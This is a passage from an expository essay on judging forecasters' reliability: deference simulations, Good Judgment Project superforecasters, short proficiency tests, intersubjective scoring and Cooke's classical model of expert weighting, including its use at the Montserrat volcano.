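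In groups of twenty, a typical agent's success correlates much more strongly with the reliability of the group's best observer (0.70) than with her own (0.20). Even a poor observer can become a good informant by asking someone more reliable, because in this version answers pass from one agent to the next without error.

In a second version, agents who ask someone who knows the truth fail to learn it up to half the time. Average success in groups of twenty falls to 64.7%, and a few good observers whom the others ask directly replace long chains of informants. If the best observer finds the truth with probability e, and an agent who asks her then learns it with probability s, asking improves the agent's chances only when es is greater than the agent's own reliability. For example, if the observer is right 90% of the time and the agent learns the truth from her in 70% of those cases, the agent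 will be right 63% of the time. An agent who would be right 65% of the time alone should therefore investigate for herself.

Barrett and colleagues also work out which networks are stable, meaning that no agent would gain by changing whom she consults, and conclude that an all-knowing designer could do no better. The simulated groups fall well short of this ideal. The best of twenty agents has an expected reliability of about 95%, which all of them could share if communication were perfect, but after 20,000 turns each the agents average 79%. A deliberator with only a few resolved questions should expect to be much further from the ideal.

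### Using real people's probabilities

*The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) replaces the invented reliabilities with real judgements. The data come from *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), in which 376 Americans were asked for the probability of each of 1,200 general knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half of the claims were true.

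Each participant becomes an agent in the simulation and gives the same probabilities the participant gave. The agents can't consult nature, and they don't pass on what others have told them. Each one has an urn that starts with a ball for every agent, including itself. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, every agent goes through the same steps:

1. It picks one of the 1,200 claims at random.
2. It draws a name from an urn. The agent with that name is its informant for the round.
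3. The program reveals whether the claim is true and computes two Brier scores on that single claim, one for the agent's own probability and one for the informant's.
4. If the informant's score is better, the agent adds a ball with the informant's name to its urn. If its own score is better or the two are equal, it adds a ball with its own name.

Suppose the agent gave a claim 60% and the informant gave it 90%. If the claim is true, the agent scores 0.16 and the informant scores a lower, better 0.01, so the agent adds a ball with the informant's name. If the claim is false, they score 0.36 and 0.81, so the agent adds a ball with its own name. Nobody keeps a record of past scores, so only the balls reflect what an agent has learned.

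Douven and Kriegeskorte run the simulation with private urns, where agents learn only from their own comparisons, and with a pooled urn. In the pooled version, the program combines all the urns at the start of each round, and every agent draws from the combined collection. Agents who have never tried an informant are then more likely to consult it if it has done well with others. They use the pool as a simple stand-in for leaderboards, citation counts and other public signs of reputation.

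### What the agents learn

In a typical run with private urns, agents came to consult the better judges more often. After 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often others had consulted an agent and its classification correctness, the share of the 1,200 claims on which its probability was on the right side of 50%, was about 0.81. The correlation with the agent's average Brier score was about −0.53, which is the desired direction because lower scores are better.

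To measure the effect of pooling, Douven and Kriegeskorte ran each version 1,000 times and found that the pooled urn identified good judges faster and more accurately. They report the gain as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large, and most of theirs are far higher. The difference in the correlations themselves is less striking. Because all the runs use the same people and claims, the results probably vary little from run to run, so a modest difference can produce a very large d.

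Pooling helps because it provides many more draws to learn from than one agent has alone. An agent with a private urn makes 1,000 draws from 376 names, or fewer than three per name, which is far too few to distinguish a good informant from a lucky one. The correlation of 0.81 comes from adding up the whole community's 376,000 draws.

Lucky informants also stay in the urns. An informant with poor judgement overall will sometimes beat the agent on a claim, and the extra ball makes the agent more likely to consult them again. Douven and Kriegeskorte call such informants "dead wood" and use them to explain why the improvement in the agents' Brier scores is greatest early in the run and then shrinks somewhat. They suggest giving each agent a second urn for failures, so the agent could remove an informant's balls after, say, three defeats.

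The improvement itself is hard to interpret, because the program gives the agent the better of the two scores, which it can identify only after seeing the answer. A real deliberator has to choose before the answer is known. Suppose two people are each right on 62% of claims, about the average that Stinson and colleagues found, and always give 80% to the side they favour. Each has an average Brier score of 0.268. If their mistakes are independent, keeping the better score on every claim would lower the average to 0.127, even though neither is a better judge than the other.

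The rule also favours self-reliance. An agent that draws its own name ties with itself and always adds another ball with that name. In a private urn, the expected share of balls with the agent's own name therefore never falls, however bad its judgement. This would reduce the benefit of consulting others over time even if there were no lucky informants.

Someone who had all 376 answers might not need to pick an informant. Stinson and colleagues found that the average of everyone's probabilities was on the right side for about 75% of claims, compared with 62% for the typical individual. Pooling that corrected for individual differences in calibration reached about 82%.

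Douven and Kriegeskorte show that a community can come to defer to its better judges through a simple habit, without anyone reasoning about track records. They say that their aim is purely descriptive, and that whether a member of the community is justified in deferring needs further argument.

### Counting wins when events are rare

The agents learn who gave the better probability on each claim, but not how much better it was. This can reward overconfidence even when half the claims are true. Suppose one informant always says 0% or 100%, another always says 30% or 70%, and both favour the right side 70% of the time. The cautious informant has the better average Brier score, 0.21 against 0.30. Yet the bold informant wins 70% of their comparisons, because whenever he is right he scores zero, the best possible score. This may partly explain why being consulted was more closely associated with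 classification correctness than with the Brier score.

With rare events the fault becomes much worse. The following calculations apply the published rule to an invented case. Suppose 2% of claims are true, and an agent gives every claim its correct probability of 2%. It consults an informant who always says 0%:

| | Agent says 2% | Informant says 0% | Who gets the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim false (98% of rounds) | 0.0004 | 0 | Informant |
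| Claim true (2% of rounds) | 0.9604 | 1 | Agent |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0200 | |

The agent has the better expected score, but the informant wins 98% of the rounds in which the agent consults him. Counting wins therefore has the same fault as Finley's percentage of correct forecasts.

Pooling reputations spreads the mistake. Suppose half of a community of 376 are deniers, who always say 0%, and the other half are accurate agents, who always say 2%. When an agent of one kind draws the name of an agent of the other, he nearly always adds a ball for the denier. After 1,000 rounds the deniers would have about 73% of the balls in the pooled urn, and in the long run 98%. If only a tenth of the community were deniers, their share would double to 20% after 1,000 rounds and eventually reach about 84%.

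The second urn for failures wouldn't help here. An informant who says 3% is closer to the truth than one who says 0%, and has a better expected Brier score. But he loses to the accurate agent in 98% of rounds, so he would usually be removed after three consultations, while the informant who says 0% would last for 150 on average.

Rewarding informants by the size of the difference in scores would remove the bias, because the expected reward would then follow the expected Brier score. In 50 rounds with one true claim, the informant would earn 49 × 0.0004, or 0.0196, and the agent would earn 0.0396. Even so, the probability that the accurate agent would be ahead is only about 60% after 100 rounds and about 93% after 500.

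The agents in the simulation can't adjust their answers to win more often, but real forecasters can, as MacKay did in his World Cup tournament. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly and the better score wins, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

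Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding a point for each event by lottery. With n forecasters, and scores rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a forecaster's chance of the point is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

The forecaster with the most points wins. Under this rule, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly if she thinks that the outcome of one event tells her nothing about the others. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster is almost sure to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the number of events needed to find a nearly best forecaster grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, rather than to its square as in the earlier proof.

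For rare events, the number needed can still be very large. In the example with 2% and 0%, the accurate forecaster would have a 50.02% chance of winning each point, and she would need about 17 million events to be 95% likely to finish ahead. The logarithmic score separates small probabilities better, but Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no competition that always rewards honesty can favour forecasters in the order of their expected logarithmic scores. A deliberator who doesn't have to offer a prize can avoid this difficulty by paying each forecaster according to their own score, or by comparing forecasts that people made for other reasons.

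### An answer in every round

Both models depend on the truth coming out quickly. Douven and Kriegeskorte's agents get an answer in every round. Someone who followed 20 AI questions that resolved each year would need 50 years to collect 1,000 answers. Pooling answers would shorten this only if people followed different questions, as the simulated agents can because each picks its own claim. A hundred deliberators who all follow the same ten questions would see only ten outcomes in total.

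A deliberator who wants forecasts about human extinction would have to fill her urn using questions that resolve sooner, without knowing whether skill at those questions carries over. The simulated agents don't have this problem, because they learn whom to consult from the same 1,200 claims they later ask about.

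## The Good Judgment Project and quicker tests of forecasting skill

The simulated agents learned whom to consult because they found out the answer in every round. Real forecasters came closer than usual to those conditions between 2011 and 2015, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. Five academic teams competed, and *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. The word "superforecaster" comes from this project, and researchers now use superforecasters as a benchmark for AI forecasters.

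### How the project chose its superforecasters

Forecasters could revise a probability as often as they liked until the question closed. The project computed a Brier score for each day and averaged these scores over days and then over questions. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their experimental group, so there was little to gain from answering only the easy ones. A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. Afterwards, the project invited the top 2% of each group to work as superforecasters in the next season.

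Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 on Brier's doubled scale in the second year. The best superforecaster that year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. Someone who was always 93% sure, and right 93% of the time, would have scored 0.13.

The questions limit what these scores can show. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports 481 questions over four seasons, which stayed open for a median of 81 days and a mean of 110. According to Kokotajlo, they generally asked about events more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. That range describes plausible forecasts rather than how often the events happened, but it means there were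 few questions on which a good forecaster would say 1%, and hardly any on which she would say 0.1%. The scores that earned superforecasters their title therefore reflect skill at telling 20% from 40% a few months ahead, rather than 0.38% from 3%.

An earlier study by Tetlock, published in 2005, offers some evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. He scored experts on shorter-term and longer-term political forecasts, inside and outside their specialties. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between experts' scores on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Between questions inside and outside an expert's specialty, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.31. A good record on short-term questions is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect better forecasts on long-term ones, and the study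 covered only questions that resolved in time for Tetlock to score them.

### How long the advantage lasted

About 70% of the superforecasters in one year were in the top 2% again the next, by Kokotajlo's account, and the correlation between one year's performance and the next year's was 0.65 across all the project's forecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 participants and 199 events over two years and called forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* makes the stronger claim that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row. This is the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time, because the first score was partly luck.

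The 70% is higher than expected from the correlation. If scores in both years followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the first year's top 2% would have stayed in the top 2% (own arithmetic). Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower correlations for the project's season-end rankings, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. With a correlation of 0.4, the expected share would be about 12%.

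A likely reason for the gap is that the project put the superforecasters in elite teams after their first good season. There they could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists those teams among five causes of the project's success, along with talent-spotting, training, ordinary teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, so a superforecaster's second-year score partly reflects her teammates' help. A deliberator who consults one superforecaster working alone should expect somewhat less accuracy than the published results show. For the volunteers as a whole, however, Kokotajlo suspects that the correlations understate how stable skill is, because a new job or a baby may have ruined some good forecasters' seasons.

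### How much of a lead to believe

A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. David Aldous, a statistician who has studied how well tournaments identify the best forecasters, starts from the fact that part of the expected Brier score is unavoidable and the same for everyone. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% and another 40%. The first does better by 0.01 on average. On any one question, though, she is 0.07 ahead if the event doesn't happen and 0.13 behind if it does.

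To say how much luck remains after n questions, let r be the correlation, across forecasters, between their scores on one question and their scores on another. Give the scores on each question a variance of 1. Lasting differences between forecasters then make up r of that variance and luck makes up the other 1 − r. When scores are averaged over n questions, the lasting part stays at r and the luck shrinks to (1 − r)/n. The share of the variance that comes from lasting differences is therefore

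r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the reliability of the n-question score. (The formula for the effective number of questions has the same denominator, but there r described how one forecaster's results rise and fall together because of shared events. Here it describes whether the same people keep doing well.) The best estimate of a forecaster's true lead over the average is the observed lead multiplied by the reliability:

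| Questions scored | Reliability if r = 0.05 | Reliability if r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

With r = 0.05, a deliberator should cut a ten-question lead by about two thirds. If a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.06 better than the group's after ten questions, the deliberator should expect a lead of about 0.02 on later questions. If the forecaster had the same lead after a hundred questions, she should expect about 0.05. The correction already allows for the leader having come first among many, because a larger field produces a larger winning margin and the same fraction of it is luck.

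Both values of r are in the range that real tournaments suggest. Atanasov and Himmelstein took 515 people from the Good Judgment Project who had worked independently, split each person's questions at random into halves of about 21 or 22, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the scores on the two halves. That implies r of about 0.12. In a later competition, where each forecaster answered about 55 questions, the correlation between scores on earlier-resolving and later-resolving questions was 0.54, which implies r of roughly 0.04. Splitting by date is the harder test, since a lucky view of some long-running crisis can raise a forecaster's scores on both halves of a random split. It is also closer to what a deliberator needs, because she wants to know how well a forecaster will do next year.

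High reliability doesn't prove skill. In the Good Judgment data, people's ratings of their own expertise were almost perfectly reliable from one half of the questions to the other, at 0.97, but their correlation with accuracy was zero. Scores on rare events can also be reliable without measuring skill. As long as none of the events happens, the forecasters who give the lowest probabilities score best every time, so r comes out near 1. The formula then barely reduces their lead, even though the high r reflects only their habit of giving low forecasts.

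### Before many questions have resolved

Most people who forecast AI have fewer than a hundred scored questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied what can be used instead, using IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Their data came from 326 volunteers and 188 questions in the 2018 season, and 547 paid online workers and 398 questions in the 2019 season. Before forecasting, participants took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

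Together, those traits accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019. They were most useful at the start. In both seasons, past performance was already the stronger predictor once 20 questions had resolved. For the 2018 volunteers, this was at first due less to their accuracy than to how many forecasts they had made. That number partly reflects how often they revised a forecast, since the analysis controlled for how many different questions they answered. Accuracy became a stronger predictor than the number of forecasts only after about 40 questions.

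With 80 resolved questions, a model that combined traits and past performance explained 57% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy on later questions in 2018, and 35% in 2019. The 57% depended on a method from educational testing, which weights each question by how well it separates strong from weak forecasters and adjusts for questions getting easier as their deadlines approach. With plain averages instead, the model explained 34%. Education was the best early predictor among the volunteers but didn't help among the paid workers, few of whom had a degree, so a rule about credentials that works for one group may not work for another.

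Atanasov and Himmelstein compared a longer list of measures on the Good Judgment data. They computed each behavioural measure on one half of a person's questions and correlated it with accuracy on the other half, so nothing could look useful merely because it fitted the same outcomes:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | The more accurate |
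| Distance from the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | Those closer to the crowd |
| Size of revisions | 0.45 | Those who moved in small steps |
| Number of revisions per question | 0.32 | Those who revised often |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | High scorers |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.25 | Those who attempted fewer |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 | High scorers |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 | The more open-minded |
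| Advanced degree | 0.01 | Neither |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | Neither |

Closeness to the crowd accounts for 36% of the differences between forecasters, and the reasoning tests account for 7% (these shares are the squares of the correlations). Most of what a novice can see from outside, which is where Goldman's tests begin, is near the bottom of the table. Fame is also a reason for caution, since the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study whom governments and journalists consulted most were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). His best-known finding from that study was that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one. But in the Good Judgment Project, the same distinction had almost no connection with accuracy.

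Behaviour is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer and seems to be a better sign of skill. Someone deciding whom to trust could check whether a forecaster of AI has published dated probabilities and adjusted them in small steps as news came in. Such a history may be available even for people with no resolved questions. It would be a weaker signal once forecasters knew it was being checked, because anyone can lower a forecast by a percentage point every week.

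### A one-hour test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, has tried to replace the nine-month tournament season with a short test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, describes a version that takes about an hour. Some of its tasks ask people to continue a pattern, update a probability on new evidence, or apply a decision rule. Another checks whether they treat 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because nine is the bigger number. The test also includes some real forecasting questions, which are scored against other people's past forecasts, so no tournament has to be running when someone takes it. The full result still takes a month or more, because those questions have to resolve first.

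In an earlier version of the paper, the complete test explained more than 60% of the variation in people's accuracy elsewhere; in the later version, it explained 75%. The cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% in the earlier version. That is far more than the reasoning tests explained in the Good Judgment data, but part of the difference may come from how well each study measured accuracy. No test can explain the part of a score that is luck. By the formula above, a test could explain 75% of the variation in observed scores only if those scores rested on at least 22 questions with r = 0.12, or 57 with r = 0.05.

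The test is better at finding the worst forecasters than at picking out the very best. Two thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile. If an employer tested a pool in which 2% of people would qualify as superforecasters and interviewed the top quarter, about one interviewee in 19 would be a superforecaster, assuming the two-thirds figure holds there (own arithmetic). This may matter less than it appears to, because the top 20% of people tested made forecasts about as accurate as those of established superforecasters. For a deliberator who wants to avoid bad advice, an hour's test seems worth the time, although it can't settle a disagreement between two forecasters who would both pass.

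### Scoring forecasters against each other

Distance from the crowd, the second line of the table above, does not require outcomes. It is an intersubjective score, computed by comparing a forecast with other people's forecasts. Intersubjective scores come in two forms.

In one, the examiner compares each forecast with the crowd's aggregate. Suppose the crowd's forecast for some event is 20%, Ann says 25% and Bob says 60%. Their squared distances from the crowd are 0.0025 and 0.16, so Ann leads on the day the question opens. To see why this could work, let t be the true probability, p a person's forecast and c the crowd's. If the crowd's error averages out to zero and has nothing to do with the person's own, the expected squared distance is

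(p − t)² + the variance of c.

The expected Brier score, as before, is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). The second term is the same for everyone in both cases, so both scores rank people by how far their forecasts are from the true probability.

The crowd's forecast can even be a better yardstick than the outcome, because an outcome is a very noisy indicator of a probability. If t is 20%, the outcome's variance, t(1 − t), is 0.16. A crowd that typically misses by ten percentage points has a variance of 0.01, one sixteenth of that. Ann is much nearer the truth than Bob, but Bob will score better against the outcome whenever the event happens, which is one time in five. He will score better against the crowd only if its forecast is above 42.5%.

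The other form asks people to predict what others will forecast. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters estimate the consensus of another group, such as a panel with a good record, and score better the closer they come. If the panel's consensus turns out to be 18%, a forecaster who predicted 20% has a squared error of 0.0004, and one who predicted 40% has a squared error of 0.048. If a forecaster expects the panel to work hard and judge well, her best strategy is to work out the right probability herself and report it. This gives people a reason to try hard on questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes.

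Squared distance shares the Brier score's weakness at small probabilities. If the crowd says 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% get the same score, although the first is a tenth of the crowd's figure and the second is almost double it. A logarithmic version would give 1.9% the better score.

### The correct dissenter

Now suppose the crowd says 20% and the true probability is 60%. Bob's forecast is exactly right, but his score is still 0.16, worse than Ann's 0.0025. If the crowd is off by an amount b, the expected squared distance is (p − t − b)² plus the variance, so the best score goes to whoever makes the same mistake as the crowd. Adding questions makes this worse. Over a hundred independent questions like this one, scoring against outcomes would almost certainly put Bob ahead, while Ann's lead on the intersubjective score would look more and more reliable.

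Reciprocal scoring puts similar pressure on Bob. In the version that Karger and colleagues tested, forecasters gave only one set of estimates, so Bob would have to report 20% to score well, and nobody would learn that he believed 60%. An organiser can instead ask for both his own forecast and his estimate of the others' forecasts. Bob can then answer 60% and 20% without hurting his score. But that score measures how well he knows other people's opinions, and his own forecast isn't scored until there is an outcome.

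Three studies support scoring forecasters by comparing them with the crowd. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that, among 894 people who made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast, intersubjective scores captured ability more efficiently than outcomes did. It also uses a simulation to identify conditions under which the crowd is a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome is. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a smaller study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. Closeness to the crowd on five or six of those events correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on the rest. Jens Witkowski and colleagues used the Good Judgment data to compare pairs of forecasters on 30 questions. In about 65% of pairs, the forecaster closer to the crowd went on to be more accurate.

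This evidence shows that people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's are more accurate on average, over questions where the crowd was mostly about right. It doesn't show how the method scores forecasters who are right when the crowd is wrong, as its developers acknowledge. In the study of 175 people, the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing strong ones, and Himmelstein and his co-authors warn that such measures may be of limited use for finding accurate people with unusual views. A variant called surrogate scoring assumes that the crowd is biased and tries to model the bias. It did slightly better than distance from the crowd alone across 14 datasets, but its results depend on that model being right.

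The data also come mostly from people who expected to be scored on outcomes. If they had expected to be scored on closeness to the crowd, many would presumably have tried to find out what the crowd thought and copy it. Their agreement would then be worth as little as that of the guru's followers. An organiser can reduce this danger by hiding the aggregate until everyone has answered, but that won't help on subjects where surveys have already published the medians.

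Atanasov and Himmelstein nevertheless expect intersubjective measures to be the most useful kind in a public tournament on existential risk, where some questions run for a century. The 2022 tournament used them. In such a tournament, these measures seem best suited to removing careless forecasters. They help least in choosing between superforecasters at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%, because the result depends on which group's forecasts are used as the crowd.

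One regression in their chapter suggests a partial solution to this. Among people with no resolved questions, the best combination of signs of skill was making first forecasts close to the crowd's on most questions and being willing to go closer to 0% or 100%. They caution that this result may come from how they computed the crowd's forecast. In any case, using these signs would rank a bold conformist above Bob.

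The contribution score does reward a useful dissenter, because it compares the crowd's accuracy with and without a given person. If 19 people say 20% and Bob says 60%, the average is 22% with him and 20% without him. If the event happens, including Bob improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.640 to 0.608, while removing any one of the other 19 would improve it slightly further. But nobody can calculate a contribution score until the outcome is known.

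## Cooke's method: testing experts on questions with known answers

Engineers who assess nuclear accidents have also faced the deliberator's problem, because reactor disasters are too rare for anyone to build up a record of predicting them, and the experts disagree. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, found a way to test the experts. The analyst mixes the questions that matter with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert's answers to the seed questions determine how much weight the analyst gives their other answers.

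Cooke named this the classical model because he scores experts with a classical hypothesis test. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews the 45 panels that had used it by 2006, on subjects including chemical plants, space debris and volcanoes. The panels mostly estimated measurable quantities that feed into a model of the risk. In a European and American study of nuclear accidents, for example, eight experts answered 77 questions about how radioactive material disperses, including 23 seed questions.

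### Scoring accuracy and information

For each quantity, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance for the third. The values divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which she gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

With ten seed questions, the expected numbers of true answers in the four ranges are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Suppose the actual numbers are 2, 3, 3 and 2. If s is the observed share in a range and p the expected share, the test statistic is

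2N × Σ s ln(s/p) = 20 × [0.4 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2.

If the expert's probabilities were right and the questions independent, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which exceeds 6.2 about 10% of the time. Her statistical accuracy score is therefore 0.10. The score is a p-value, although Cooke originally called it the calibration score. It is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if her probabilities were right.

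The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, for the pattern 1, 4, 4, 1: one answer below the expert's 5% value, four between that and her median, four between her median and her 95% value, and one above it. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, gets only 0.55. She would have scored 0.83 if she had deliberately set one range too high and one too low to contain the answer. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, whether the scheme rewards experts for honesty on each question. Cooke and Goossens claim only that, over a large number of questions, an expert gets the highest expected weight by stating what she believes.

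The second score, called information, is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst takes a scale that runs from a little below the lowest value under consideration to a little above the highest, and measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a flat one. The information for a question is the sum of p ln(p/w) over the ranges, where p is a range's probability and w is its share of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2), or 0.55. One who answers 45, 50 and 55 gets 1.76. The expert's score is the average over all questions.

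### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are three invented experts who answered the same ten seed questions, with ranges of the same width on every question:

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | 5% to 95% range | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 79% |
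| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 45 to 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.6% |

C is overconfident. Six of the ten answers fell outside C's ranges, when only about one should have. C's information score is three times A's, but this can't make up for an accuracy score more than 400 times lower. If eight had fallen outside, C's share would have been about one in 60,000.

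The model also gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The theory behind the long-run reward for honesty requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value, so the software uses the one that gives the weighted average of the experts' distributions the best product score on the seed questions. In 15 of the 45 panels, this left a single expert with all the weight.

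Statistical accuracy measures how well an expert's probabilities match observed frequencies. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke compares two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days, using each probability from 5% to 95% equally often. When the first gives a probability, it rains on exactly that share of days. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when he gives one above 50%, it always does. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 when converted to the scale used here, but Cooke calls him wildly inaccurate. The second forecaster would still be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Cooke's measure suits someone who needs to know how far to trust a stated range, such as an engineer setting a safety margin.

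### The Montserrat volcano

In 1976 a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe showed signs of erupting. The authorities evacuated people for several months, but the feared eruption never came. The scientists had quarrelled in public, and *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes the loss of credibility that followed. When the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active in July 1995 after 400 quiet years, the scientists there tried Cooke's method, the first use of a formal procedure of this kind in a volcanic emergency.

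More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the island's observatory over nearly ten years, and nearly all of them took the test. Aspinall and his colleagues had written the seed questions hastily in the first weeks, to test reasoning about hazards rather than scholarship. One question was what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash) had caused worldwide, and another was the published cost of a well-known evacuation.

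At the model's normal setting, the highest weight in the group was 48,000 times the lowest. The analyst can narrow the gap by lowering the "power" of the test, which means calculating the accuracy score as if there had been fewer seed questions. At half power the ratio was 174 to 1, and at one-third power it was 27 to 1. Aspinall says people who commission such studies often find the narrower spread easier to accept.

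Lowering the power can change how the experts rank. Scoring the three invented experts at one third power raises C's share from 0.6% to 21% and puts B, at 43%, ahead of A, at 36%. With only three or four questions' worth of evidence against them, overconfident experts gain more from their narrow ranges than they lose through their misses.

Cooke and Goossens found that the optimised cut-off would have given one expert all the weight in a Montserrat panel of 11 people and eight seed questions, and again in a follow-up with 77 people and five questions. Five questions are far too few to justify relying on one expert. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has a 19% chance of capturing at least four answers out of five, so about 14 of 77 such people would look well calibrated by luck. Aspinall preferred a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke says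 that this isn't really consistent with the theory of scoring rules but has worked well in practice.

The scientists used the weighted answers to put probabilities on the branches of an event tree of what the volcano might do next. They then fed probabilities like these into simulations of how many people might die. After a meeting in Antigua in December 1997, *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) used the group's findings to estimate the probabilities of fatalities, to help with decisions and planning on the island. A September 2001 analysis calculated how far the risk would fall if the exclusion zone's boundary moved further from the volcano, and compared the volcanic risk with the risk from hurricanes and earthquakes.

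*Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that by 2009 the eruption had killed 21 citizens and led to the evacuation of about 60% of the island. Aspinall writes that the procedure was the basis of many scientific decisions about hazards, but he doesn't name an evacuation or a boundary that a government chose because of the weights. He thinks the procedure's benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks, partly because it gave a voice to junior staff whom a traditional hierarchy would have ignored. But Aspinall ran the elicitations, and his opinion doesn't tell us whether equal weights would have forecast the eruption any worse.

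### Tests on new questions

In the 45 early panels, performance weighting almost always beat equal weighting. But this comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights, and it scored the results by the model's own measure, the product of accuracy and information. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes both choices. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The questions the experts were consulted about would be ideal, but their answers are seldom available, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions instead.

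Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the result on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels. A result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in five if the methods were equally good.

Cooke replied that removing questions one at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and their weights are proportional to the probability each gave to the tosses so far. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight, and the combined forecast is correctly 0.5. If we remove one tail, the first expert has four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability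 of only 0.32. The same bias appears whichever toss we remove, because removing a result shifts weight towards the expert who predicted it badly.

Cooke's own test used 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each. He split each panel's questions into halves, set the weights on one half and scored them on the other, then did the reverse. He reports that performance weighting won 20 of the 26 runs, and gives the probability of doing that well by luck as 0.0012. But that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%, and even that assumes the runs were independent, which they were not, because both runs on a panel used the same experts. The result still supports performance weighting, but less strongly than he claimed.

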